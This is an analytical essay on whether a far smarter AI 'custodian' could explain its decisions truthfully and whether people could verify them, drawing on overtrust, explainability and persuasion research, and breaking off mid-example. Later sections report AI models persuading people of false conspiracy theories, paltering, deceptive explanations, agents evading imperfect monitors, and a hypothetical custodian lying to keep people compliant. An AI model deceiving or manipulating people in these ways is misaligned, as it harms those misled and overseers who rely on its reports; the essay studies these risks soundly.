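With the easy maze she solves it herself, so an explanation changes nothing. With the hard maze and a slow check, she accepts the AI's answer and takes on its mistakes. A quick check makes it worth her while to look for them, and so does a larger reward. In general, checking is better than accepting when

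c < (1 − p)(B − s)

where c is the time to check, p is the chance that the AI is right, B is the value of a right answer, and s is the time to solve. For the hard maze in the second and third rows, the limit is four minutes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI was right about 80 percent of the time, close to how often people were right alone. When the AI was wrong, the path it gave as an explanation went through a wall. Highlighting the path did not detectably change overtrust in small or medium mazes but reduced it in the largest ones, which were 50 squares by 50. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were tedious to follow, and people who got them overtrusted the AI about as much as people who got no explanation.

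In an exploratory test with just 15 people, nobody accepted a wrong answer when the path turned blue after crossing a wall. Overtrust also fell when the reward for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. Vinas and colleagues' bonus for rating a drug correctly had no such effect, perhaps because the maze players, unlike the people rating the drug, knew when they hadn't checked.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more broadly, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the answer. They listed 29 published comparisons. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed checking, people and AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 had that result, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough to produce it without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified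 the explanations after the results were known, and a sceptic might have classified some differently.

On this view, an explanation can help people judge a single decision without being faithful. For example, a path through a maze is easy to check however the AI found it. A faithful account of which facts counted most may not help, because an AI can weigh relevant facts sensibly and still be wrong. Faithfulness matters more for predicting the AI's later decisions.

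### Evidence, practice and second thoughts

If checking is what matters, giving people the evidence behind an answer should help. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on eight factual claims, such as one about whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI got half of them wrong. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third read neither.

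| | Explained verdict | Explained uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts were too small to rule out chance. People in every group said they relied on the documents at least as much as on anything else. Since everyone had the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced overtrust. People who got an explanation were less likely to read all the evidence, perhaps because the explanation seemed to summarise it. Putting the evidence before the explanation might therefore lead more people to check a custodian's decisions.

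Explanations that point to evidence may also help experts. For *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues recorded 1,440 decisions by teams drawn from 23 experienced quiz players. Each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers and explanations, then gave its final answer. Teams abandoned a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion only 1.7 percent of the time, but more than 10 percent of the time when both systems gave the same wrong answer. If a custodian consisted of many agents that usually agreed, their agreement might similarly persuade people, even if they were all making the same mistake.

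Teams were 12 percent more likely to give up a wrong answer when the explanation cited particular clues in the question. Players were also drawn to quotations and familiar wording, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right. These are correlations, since nobody assigned the explanations at random, and systems that cited clues may have been better in other ways.

The quiz teams had to commit themselves before they saw any advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they can rely on an AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such methods reduced overtrust but also made people reject more good advice. Participants did best with the methods they liked and trusted least. The effect of timing may depend on the task. Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making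 in face matching*, compared advice that appeared with the faces to advice that did not, and concluded that neither arrangement suits every use.

On average, explanations of AI advice improve people's accuracy very little. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from experiments in which 7,706 people received AI advice with or without explanations. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, so a random person with explanations would do better than one without them about 52.5 percent of the time. When Haag excluded studies at high risk of bias, the improvement was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant.

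Averages like this may hide a difference between people who find out how their decisions turn out and people who don't. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies and compared people working with an AI to the better of the person or the AI alone. When people got explanations and learned the right answer after each case, the combination did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the estimate is uncertain enough to include no advantage. When they got explanations but not the right answers, it did 0.31 standard deviations worse. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences could be responsible. But feedback would plausibly help, because it lets people learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes.

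### Decisions that people can neither check nor refuse

Some of a custodian's decisions would be like the mazes in being very hard to work out but easy to check. A surgical timetable for a whole country might be far too complex for any human to plan, but a nurse could still check that it never puts one surgeon in two places at once. The maze experiments suggest that explanations would be most useful for problems of this kind.

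Most decisions about who gets what would be harder to check. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that picks the nearest of three exits from a maze and shows the path to it. The path proves that people can get out that way, but to check that the other exits are further, they would need to see the shortest paths to all three. Similarly, a family could check that its new flat has three bedrooms, but to check that the custodian had allocated the district's flats as well as possible, it would have to compare an enormous number of other allocations. It couldn't check a forecast of floods 30 years from now until then. Explanations have helped least with similar decisions, and experience with present-day systems suggests that the custodian's explanations would mainly make people more willing to agree.

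The experiments measure overtrust by people's choices, but people under a custodian might have no choice to make. The man forbidden to move to the coast has to stay where he is whether or not he believes the explanation. For him, overtrust would mean failing to object, appeal, or notice that the decision had harmed him. A woman told by the custodian that a new medicine suited her heart might blame her dizziness on age and never mention it.

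A lack of appeals would be poor evidence that explanations had led people to accept mistaken decisions. Suppose the custodian makes 50 mistaken decisions in a town and people appeal against 10 of them. The people affected by the other 40 may have believed the explanation, but some may have thought that an appeal was hopeless or feared that it would count against them. To tell these groups apart, someone other than the custodian would have to ask people in private whether they thought the decision was right.

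Effort matters here too, but the reward for checking would depend on how often justified appeals succeed. Imagine that a larger flat is worth 100 hours of effort to a family and that 5 percent of refusals are mistaken. If every justified appeal succeeds, it makes sense for the family to spend up to five hours on checking and appealing. If only one in ten succeeds, the limit falls to half an hour. People who learned that the custodian rarely reversed its decisions would have good reason to stop looking for errors, and they would then report fewer of them to the custodian.

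### Would it be wrong to trust a reliable custodian?

A defender of the custodian could reply that people should trust it if it is nearly always right. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60 percent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. Over 100,000 decisions, the person would make 40,000 mistakes and the AI would make one. Someone who always followed the AI would have an overtrust rate of 100 percent, because they would accept its only mistake, but they could hardly do better. If they caught that mistake but also overruled 1 percent of the AI's correct decisions, they would do much worse.

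Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge a person's strategy rather than the outcome. Relying on an adviser is sensible if, given what the person knows beforehand, the adviser is more likely to be right than they are. This standard rightly allows that a person can accept a wrong decision without being foolish. It also fits the maze calculation, in which a player facing a ten-minute maze should spend no more than 12 seconds checking if the AI were right 99 percent of the time.

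But the reply holds only if people know how reliable the custodian is, and they can't learn that from an explanation. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, distinguish trust, which is a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which rests on consistent performance and results that people can verify. They want qualified experts to test and certify AI systems instead of trying to win trust with explanations after the fact. To be 95 percent confident that a custodian errs less than once in 100,000 decisions, the experts would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. About 300 would be enough to show that it errs less than once in 100.

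Those checks would have to cover each kind of decision, because a perfect record with medicines is little evidence of good decisions about housing. They would also have to be independent, since people would otherwise have to trust the custodian's own figures. Experts could mark a decision as correct only if they could tell that it was, so a good record on decisions that people can check is only indirect evidence about the others.

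The custodian could make more of its decisions checkable by attaching forecasts to its explanations. When it refused the man's move, it could say that the coast road had an 80 percent chance of flooding at least twice within five years. He would learn little from one forecast, but independent record-keepers could collect thousands and check whether events the custodian called 80 percent likely happened about 80 percent of the time. This would give people the kind of feedback that most experiments left out.

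Refusals would still be hard to judge, because nobody sees how the refused person would have fared. The custodian could randomly choose a few of the people it would otherwise refuse and let them move, so that others could compare them with the people it did refuse. But this would only test how well the custodian predicted what happens to people, not whether it gave enough weight to the man's wish to live by the sea, so its decision could still be against his interest even if every forecast behind it was right.

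## Can a far smarter explainer be both truthful and understood?

The man who wants to live by the sea might accept every forecast of flooding and still ask how the custodian weighed the danger against his wish. Even if the custodian is honest and wants him to understand, its greater ability could make its answer hard for him to understand, because it may have taken thousands of things into account, and he cannot think about that many at once.

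Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this problem can't be fully solved, because an advanced AI will make some decisions for which no explanation is both entirely accurate and comprehensible. His example is a lender whose neural network uses 100 facts about each applicant. A list of all 100 facts and every weight in the network would be a complete explanation, but it would just be a copy of the network, and the applicant would learn nothing useful from it. If the lender instead named the one or two facts that mattered most, the applicant would understand, but the explanation would leave out the other facts that contributed, and a system that used only the top two might have reached a different decision.

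An explanation can be too long to follow even if each step is simple. Yampolskiy imagines a chess program that justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent had three possible replies to each of the first 11 moves, a full proof would have to cover 3¹¹, or 177,147, sequences of moves. Hardly anyone would get through them all, even though any chess player could follow a single sequence.

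Yampolskiy also makes a weaker argument, which treats decisions as if they were mathematical statements and explanations as if they were proofs. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that some true statements about numbers have no proof, so Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But a custodian would compute its decisions, and a record of the computation would explain a decision whether or not some related theorem had a proof. The record might be far too long to read, which is the problem of length again.

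### Incomplete without being misleading

Yampolskiy compares the custodian to a parent whose five-year-old asks where babies come from. The parent might say that a seed from the father and an egg from the mother join in the mother's tummy, or that a stork brings the baby. Yampolskiy presents both as answers people resort to when the listener can't follow the full account, but only the stork story is false. The seed-and-egg answer tells the child very little, yet most of what she later learns about cells and DNA will add to it, whereas she would have to unlearn the stork story.

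The lender's short explanation, "These two facts counted most," is true, although it leaves out 98 others. It misleads the applicant only if he takes it to mean that nothing else counted. Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study often made this sort of mistake, so an honest custodian would need to say what its explanation leaves out.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, distinguishes harmless simplifications from harmful ones by drawing on the philosopher Michael Strevens's theory that a simplification succeeds if it distorts only things that make no difference to the outcome. For example, the ideal gas law assumes that gas particles never affect one another. This is false, but at low pressure and high temperature it makes almost no difference to how pressure, volume and temperature are related. In 2021, a Dutch health institute simplified its model of nitrogen pollution by limiting the spread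 of nitrogen from roads to 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This made the calculations easier but put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the limit.

By this standard, the custodian could leave out 98 considerations or not depending on how much they might have mattered. Suppose it gives the man's flood risk 50 points against the move and his wish to live by the sea 30 points in favour, for a balance of 20 points against. If everything else could shift the balance by at most 10 points, the custodian could mention only the flood risk and the wish without misleading him about why it refused. If everything else could shift it by 30 points, the same explanation would leave out something that might have reversed the decision.

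Sullivan concludes that the leading kinds of explanation for today's systems, including counterfactual ones, often fail this test. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with software that detects fake reviews. Explanations that report the model's internal workings may seem opaque or arbitrary to users, while explanations that people find useful may have little to do with what the model did. So an explainer can face Yampolskiy's choice without being smarter than people, though a custodian would presumably face it more often.

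A short explanation can also mislead by relying on something the listener already believes. Suppose the man wrongly thinks that the coast road floods every winter, when the custodian refused because it expects one enormous flood within 30 years. If it says only "flood risk", he will be satisfied partly because of his mistake. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) acknowledges that one could call such explanations lies by omission, although it reserves the word "lie" for statements that the system knows to be false. An honest custodian would sometimes have to explain more than it takes to satisfy people.

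### Counting the possible explanations

Yampolskiy also makes a mathematical argument based on file compression. No method can shorten every file without losing information, because there are fewer short files than long ones. If a complete explanation is a shortened description of how a system decides, some systems have no complete explanation shorter than themselves.

A small example shows how severe this limit is. Suppose a custodian considers 20 yes-or-no facts about each family that asks for a larger flat. The facts can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. A policy gives an answer, yes or no, for every combination, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible policies. That number has 315,653 digits. Now suppose the custodian may use 1,000 bits to explain its policy, which is about 125 characters of ordinary computer text. There are 2^1,000 different messages of that length, so they can single out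 at most that many policies. The share of all policies that they can describe exactly is

2^1,000 / 2^1,048,576 = 1 / 2^1,047,576

An approximate explanation hardly helps. For almost every policy, even the best 1,000-bit explanation matches the policy in at most 52 percent of situations, which is barely better than tossing a coin. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses a standard bound on chance agreement that also applies here. If someone picks a policy at random, the probability that one particular explanation matches it in more than 52 percent of situations is less than e⁻⁸³⁸. There are about e⁶⁹³ possible explanations, so the probability that any of them does so well is less than e⁻¹⁴⁵.

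This argument applies to policies picked at random, almost all of which are senseless, so it doesn't prove that a custodian's decisions must be inexplicable. Under a random policy, changing one trivial fact about a family would reverse the decision half of the time. A custodian that was trying to house people well would treat similar families similarly, and this regularity makes a short explanation possible. For example, the rule "Grant the request if at least 12 of the 20 facts favour it" covers all 1,048,576 situations in one sentence.

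The argument also doesn't apply to some less tidy policies. For example, a policy might give each fact some number of points, positive or negative, and grant a request if the total is high enough. There are fewer than 2^400 different policies of this kind over 20 facts, so 400 bits would be enough to identify any of them. More generally, Rao argues that if a system has a short description, that description is a complete explanation.

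A short description may still be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that compressing a file does not make its contents any clearer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants were worse at predicting a model's output when they could see its formula, which used eight facts, than when it was hidden. A list of 20 weights would probably be even harder to follow.

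Rao also proves that for any system, random or regular, an explanation much simpler than the system must be wrong about at least one case. He measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that gives the same answers. This limit may matter little, because one error in 1,048,576 situations would satisfy the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that an explanation gives an answer for every situation, but a custodian's explanation doesn't have to. "Nobody may move into a house less than three metres above the sea" could be both short and always true, because it doesn't cover any other house. So people can still have simple, true statements about a complex custodian, even though they can't have a simple, perfect substitute for it.

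A custodian could also explain only the cases close to a particular decision. In the example with 20 facts, it could tell a family which single changes would have reversed the decision. This would take 20 bits, one for each fact, even if the policy were random. Rao shows more generally that, for explanations of a given complexity, accounting for the cases near one decision is on average no harder than accounting for all of them. But the 20 bits would cover only the family's situation and 20 others, so they would barely help the family predict what the custodian decided for its neighbours.

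### A rule that is right 95 percent of the time

A real custodian's policy would probably follow some regular patterns, with many exceptions. The custodian might find that a simple rule about household size and waiting time matches 95 percent of its housing decisions, and truthfully tell people so. That would be a closer match than present-day methods achieve. In tests that Sullivan cites, the best method for showing which facts mattered most agreed with the system it was explaining almost 85 percent of the time.

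If the custodian makes 200 housing decisions a year in one town, about 10 will break the rule. People will probably talk about those 10 more than the other 190, and look for what the families have in common. Suppose the neighbours know 20 other things about each family, such as whether it wrote a thank-you note or has a garden, and none of these affected the decisions. If the answer to each is yes for half the families in town, independently of the others, there is about a 90 percent chance that at least 8 of the 10 families will have the same answer on at least one of them.

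Somebody could then claim that the rule holds except for families who write notes. A coincidence that strong would almost never occur across all 200 decisions. The rule makes coincidences more likely to mislead people because it leaves them only 10 decisions to explain, and a false theory can easily fit 10. They might also trust the theory more because it builds on the custodian's own rule.

Telling people to expect about 10 exceptions would make each one less surprising, but the overall accuracy could still mislead them. Suppose 20 of the 200 applicants live alone and all 10 exceptions are among them. The rule is then wrong about half of those who live alone and no one else. The errors of the Dutch nitrogen model similarly fell mainly on one group. An honest custodian would have to say where the rule fails as well as how often. It could also explain the 10 exceptions one by one, which would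 be much less work for everyone than explaining all 200 decisions.

### Ideas that people may be unable to grasp

The difficulty so far has been the number of facts, each of which people could have understood by itself. A custodian might also use ideas that no person could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an idea an alien concept if a machine relies on it and nobody can effectively translate it into human terms. They distinguish alien concepts from merely unfamiliar ones, which people could learn with effort or a good explanation.

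Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that alien concepts don't matter much "explanatory optimism". The strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain kind of intelligence, and the weak form holds that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present this as a conjecture, offer no arguments that it is true, and leave others to define which intelligences it covers. They do argue that researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks need at least the weak form to be true, which gives those researchers a reason to hope for it but isn't evidence for it.

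They compare the idea to the physicist David Deutsch's 2011 theory that some minds are universal explainers. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. If something similar is true of understanding, a custodian might think faster than people and remember more, but none of its explanations would be permanently beyond them. One weakness of the comparison is that someone could work through a custodian's calculation by hand and reach the same answer without understanding why it was right.

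Yampolskiy allows that people with infinite time might follow a superintelligence's explanations, but thinks they would fail in practice. Someone who followed one step a second, without sleep, would need almost 32 years to finish an argument of a billion steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are optimistic about people who have sufficient time, memory aids and good, concise explanations. Even if they are right, this would be little help to a man who wants to know this year why he can't move. It could matter much more over several generations, because teams could share the work and find shorter ways to teach what they had learned.

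In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that people call something impossible either because a proof rules it out, given certain assumptions, or because they can't see any way to do it. The counting argument is a proof, but it assumes that the policy is random. The claim that even the smartest human could never understand some of a superintelligence's decisions is closer to the second kind of impossibility. Yampolskiy supports it mainly with comparisons, for example that people can keep about seven items in mind while a machine might keep a trillion.

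Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that people and machines invent new words for ideas that only one side has. They assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently. They acknowledge that a long enough description in ordinary language might convey any idea a machine has, but think it would be too clumsy to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form words such as "houseboat".

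Others expect the gap to close by itself as models improve, because today's models have far more ideas in common with people than earlier ones did. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this overlap grew while machines were approaching human ability, and that machines that surpass it are likely to widen the gap.

Hewitt and colleagues tested the proposal on a small scale by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary without changing the rest of the model. One word controlled the length of its answers, and another made them more varied. This shows that people can teach a machine a word for a human idea, but under a custodian, people would need to learn words for the machine's ideas, which may be much harder. A third word, for the model's own notion of a good answer, comes closer to this. The researchers report that it helped them see what kinds of answer the model rates as good.

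Suppose a custodian notices a quality of streets that keeps neighbours on good terms for decades and that no human word describes. It calls the quality "brell" and shows people 50 streets, some with brell and some without. Anyone who can then sort 20 new streets correctly has learned something, since a person who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time. People who couldn't pass this test might still start saying that their street has no brell, and the word would then give them an illusion of understanding.

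A familiar word could be worse than a new one. If the custodian called the quality "friendliness", people would assume they already knew what it meant. Hewitt and colleagues make this point about the "sentiment neuron" that researchers found in a language model. The familiar name makes it easy to forget that the model's version of sentiment probably differs from the human one. Hewitt and colleagues also say that a new word can succeed only if the idea is within the learner's reach. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's notion of things a person can't yet do alone but can do with help.

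### Teaching chess champions what a machine knows

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas to the people most likely to be able to learn them. AlphaZero is a program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its neural network for patterns of activity associated with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if another AI system could learn it from examples and it seemed to contain something found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

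The pupils were four grandmasters, including the former world champions Vladimir Kramnik and Hou Yifan. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four ideas. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of the continuations it had considered, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

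| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the opponent's defences, and then withdrew the bishop. One grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but called AlphaZero's way clever after seeing it. He solved none of the four puzzles on that idea before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

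Other lessons failed. One grandmaster solved a puzzle about valuing space over captured pieces before the lesson, but missed the right move in a puzzle on the same idea afterward. Some players even mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that these players fell back on strategies they knew better.

The results are encouraging, but only four grandmasters took part, and the fourth improved by just one puzzle. The new puzzles may also have been easier than the old ones, since the difficulty varied and no comparison group took both tests without the lesson. The researchers also discarded any idea that another AI system couldn't learn, which removed many of the ideas that would have been hardest to teach. The experiment therefore suggests that people can learn some of what only a machine knows, but it can't show whether AlphaZero also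 has alien concepts.

The grandmasters still missed more than half of the puzzles after the lesson, despite having studied chess for much of their lives. Most people under a custodian would know far less about floods or housing than Kramnik knows about chess. But the grandmasters had limited time and couldn't ask questions. Schut and colleagues suggest letting people try their own moves and see how AlphaZero would respond, and a custodian could easily offer something similar.

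### Explaining the purpose instead of the mechanism

People don't have to understand how AlphaZero chooses its moves to know what the result will be. Yudkowsky has pointed out that a person can confidently predict that a much stronger player will win without being able to predict its moves. If the person could predict every move, they could play just as well themselves. Chess ratings turn this kind of prediction into a number. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

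1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A chess player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 0.99 per game. The formula uses nothing about the rules of chess, only the players' past results and the assumption that both are trying to win.

This suggests another way for a custodian to explain itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations by mechanism, which trace the steps that cause something, from explanations by purpose, which they call telic. A doctor can explain a heartbeat by describing how the muscle contracts, or by saying that the heart beats to pump blood around the body. The custodian could describe how it combined thousands of measurements of tides, roads and hospitals, or it could say that it refused the man's move in order to keep him from drowning.

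The explanation by mechanism would grow longer as the custodian took more into account, but the explanation by purpose could stay the same length. It would also be faithful if the custodian really chose actions by how well they prevented drowning.

If the man believed this explanation, he would have no reason to think the custodian was punishing him for an old complaint. He could also predict that few people on that coast would drown, and that he would have a better chance with a house on the cliff. But he still couldn't predict most individual decisions, because even when people know what the custodian is trying to bring about, a much smarter mind may go about it in ways that would never occur to them.

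Chess is also unusually simple, because both players have one aim and know what it is. A custodian would have to balance many aims, such as keeping people safe, respecting their wishes and sharing out hospital places. "I considered both your safety and your wishes" could be true of any decision. To be informative, the custodian would have to say how much of one aim it gives up for another. It might say that it lets people who badly want to move accept up to a 1 in 10,000 extra risk of death a year, and that the risk at the house he chose is 1 in 500. He would then know roughly how it had weighed his wish against the danger, even without knowing how it had calculated the risk, and he could object that the limit was too strict.

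A stated purpose, like a refusal, would need to come with forecasts that people could check. Otherwise the custodian could say that it granted one move and refused another for the sake of safety, and nobody could tell whether safety had anything to do with either decision. But even if drownings on the coast stayed as rare as it had forecast, it might also be pursuing something else.

Small errors in describing a purpose can matter a great deal. Schut and colleagues noticed that AlphaZero sometimes chose a slow route to victory where grandmasters would have tried to finish quickly. Nothing in its training had rewarded it for winning sooner. Someone who knew only that it was trying to win might have taken such moves for mistakes or part of a hidden plan, but they would have made sense to someone who also knew that it didn't matter how long the win took.

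If a custodian said it cared only about safety when it was also trying to keep road costs down, people would be puzzled when it turned down a safe but remote house on the cliff. They might invent a reason, and would probably make the same mistake about other remote places. A false account of its purpose could mislead them about every decision it makes, while a false account of how it reached one decision might mislead them only about that decision.

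## Would a custodian explain truthfully, and could people tell?

A custodian that could explain its purpose truthfully might still give a false explanation, perhaps to reduce appeals or because it thought a comforting story would do people more good than the real reason. How much this would matter depends partly on how well false explanations persuade people, and today's AI systems are persuasive enough for researchers to measure that.

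### Arguing for what is false

In a 2024 experiment by Costello and other researchers, conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether an AI could strengthen such beliefs just as easily. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. A fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

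In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Their average belief in their theory started at about 55 points. It fell by 12.1 points on average when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour, a difference small enough to be chance. Arguing for the truth was more effective only at producing large changes in belief. Sixteen percent of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

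People whom the model misled rated its arguments as stronger, said they had learned more that was new, and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more. This may be partly because they had picked theories they half believed, so the misleading model was agreeing with them. Still, people finding a custodian's explanations friendly and informative would not be evidence that it was being honest.

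The false beliefs were easy to reverse. The researchers told the people in that group that the model had misled them, and a second copy of it then rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, one participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction. But these corrections came within minutes, from researchers who knew that the model had lied. A custodian's false explanation might stand for years, and someone else would have to discover that it was false.

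The second experiment used ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, and got much the same results. In the third, with 818 people, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when it argued in favour, about two-thirds less than before. In 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not try to, and often argued against it instead. When it did try, it had 64 percent of the effect of ordinary GPT-4o.

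The model could still mislead people because true statements can support a false conclusion. In the third experiment, only 6 percent of its claims for the theories were clearly false. Costello and colleagues call misleading people with true statements paltering, and note that fact-checkers who examine one claim at a time would find little to object to. A custodian could palter by telling the man who wants to live on the coast that three houses on his chosen street had flooded in ten years, without adding that burst pipes caused all three floods.

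In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory regardless of its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points. All four were among the most advanced models of their time, so greater ability does not seem to make a model honest or dishonest. Honesty probably depends on how developers train the model, and the same may be true of a custodian.

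The participants also wrote social media posts about their theories. Far fewer people were willing to post in support of a theory after hearing the case against it. People who heard the case for a theory believed it more but were hardly more willing to say so in public. If people under a custodian behaved similarly, those who had accepted a false explanation might not mention it, and a neighbour who knew better would have no chance to correct them.

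Short explanations can mislead people too. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then revise each rating after seeing an AI's verdict. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written by the language model GPT-3. Some of the verdicts were wrong. When the verdict on a news headline was wrong, adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72 points.

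Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional, as false news often is. A simpler reason may be that people who had already rated a headline correctly had little to change when an honest explanation agreed with them.

People who did well on a test of resisting their first, intuitive answer were not detectably harder to deceive. But people found explanations less credible when the reason did not support the verdict, which gave them some protection. For example, "The coast road floods every winter, and you would be cut off" supports refusing the man's move, whether or not the road really floods, while "The coast road is old" does not. A custodian far smarter than people would seldom give a reason that failed to support its decision. People would have to check whether the road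 floods, and they couldn't do that from the explanation alone.

### A story that keeps people working

These experimenters told the models to mislead people, while a custodian would need its own motive. A common motive among humans is to get more work out of someone. Live-streamers in China perform for viewers who may send them gifts, and a platform's algorithm determines how many viewers find them. Many streamers rely on agencies to tell them what the algorithm promotes. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed three of these agencies for nine months and interviewed 24 streamers and 13 agency staff for *Institutionalizing Folk Theories of Algorithms*.

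The staff could not see how the algorithm worked, and among themselves they treated it as volatile and beyond anyone's control. One manager described recruiting many newcomers, knowing that some would succeed but not which, and then spending money on those the algorithm happened to favour. But the agencies told the streamers that the algorithm was fair and rewarded effort. Seven streamers recalled hearing that it "doesn't care who you are, only what you do".

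The agencies profited from this story. They sold equipment that the algorithm supposedly favored, including a microphone for 4,000 yuan that cost about 2,500 elsewhere. When one streamer spent 10,000 yuan on a camera and saw no improvement, the agency suggested better make-up or a new background. A manager told the researchers that most streamers blamed themselves for failing, and that this kept them going. An executive said that streamers who believed in the algorithm would work hard for free.

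In the experiments on superstition, people developed an illusion of control that nobody intended, whereas the agencies taught one because it was useful to them. Their advice was partly true, since viewers probably do leave when the sound is bad, but one manager admitted that good equipment doesn't necessarily bring success. A company can also benefit from saying nothing. Xiao and colleagues cite research on Uber drivers, many of whom believed that the company would penalise them for declining too many rides. Uber never confirmed this, but did little to correct the belief, which made drivers more compliant.

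A custodian would have no microphones to sell, but it might want people to be calm, busy or obedient. Suppose it allocates larger flats purely by household size and waiting time. It could still claim to favour volunteers, so that more people would help keep the streets clean. Unlike the agencies, it would know exactly how false its claim was. Some people would volunteer for years, and those who got no flat would conclude that they hadn't done enough.

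A custodian might also give false reasons without anyone planning it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) analyses AI agents that earn rewards for completing tasks and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Suppose breaking a rule earns an agent 10 extra points, and the monitor catches one violation in five and deducts 30 points. The average penalty is only 6 points, so training favours breaking the rule. The paper argues that training can favour motivated reasoning in a similar way, even if nobody scores the reasoning. A custodian trained like this might believe the reasons it gave, even though they did not produce its decisions.

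### Misleading people with the truth

A custodian that never said anything false could still get people to accept decisions that were bad for them. Economists study this with a model called Bayesian persuasion. In their usual example, a prosecutor who wants a conviction chooses which witnesses to question and which tests to order, then must report all the results honestly. Although the judge knows what the prosecutor is doing, a careful choice of tests can lead the judge to convict twice as many defendants as are guilty.

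To apply the same numbers to a custodian, suppose it refuses 100 requests to move. Thirty of the refusals serve the people who asked, and 70 do not. Everyone knows these proportions, but nobody knows which group they are in. People accept a refusal if they think it is at least 50 percent likely to serve them, and otherwise they appeal. If the custodian explains nothing, each person puts that chance at 30 percent, so all 100 appeal. If it explains everything, the 30 people whom the refusal serves accept it and the other 70 appeal.

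Now suppose that an official flood map covers the houses in all 30 of the refusals that serve people, and in 30 of the 70 that do not, which is three-sevenths of them. The custodian truthfully tells each person whether their house is on the map, and nothing else. Someone who hears that it is can work out the chance that the refusal serves them:

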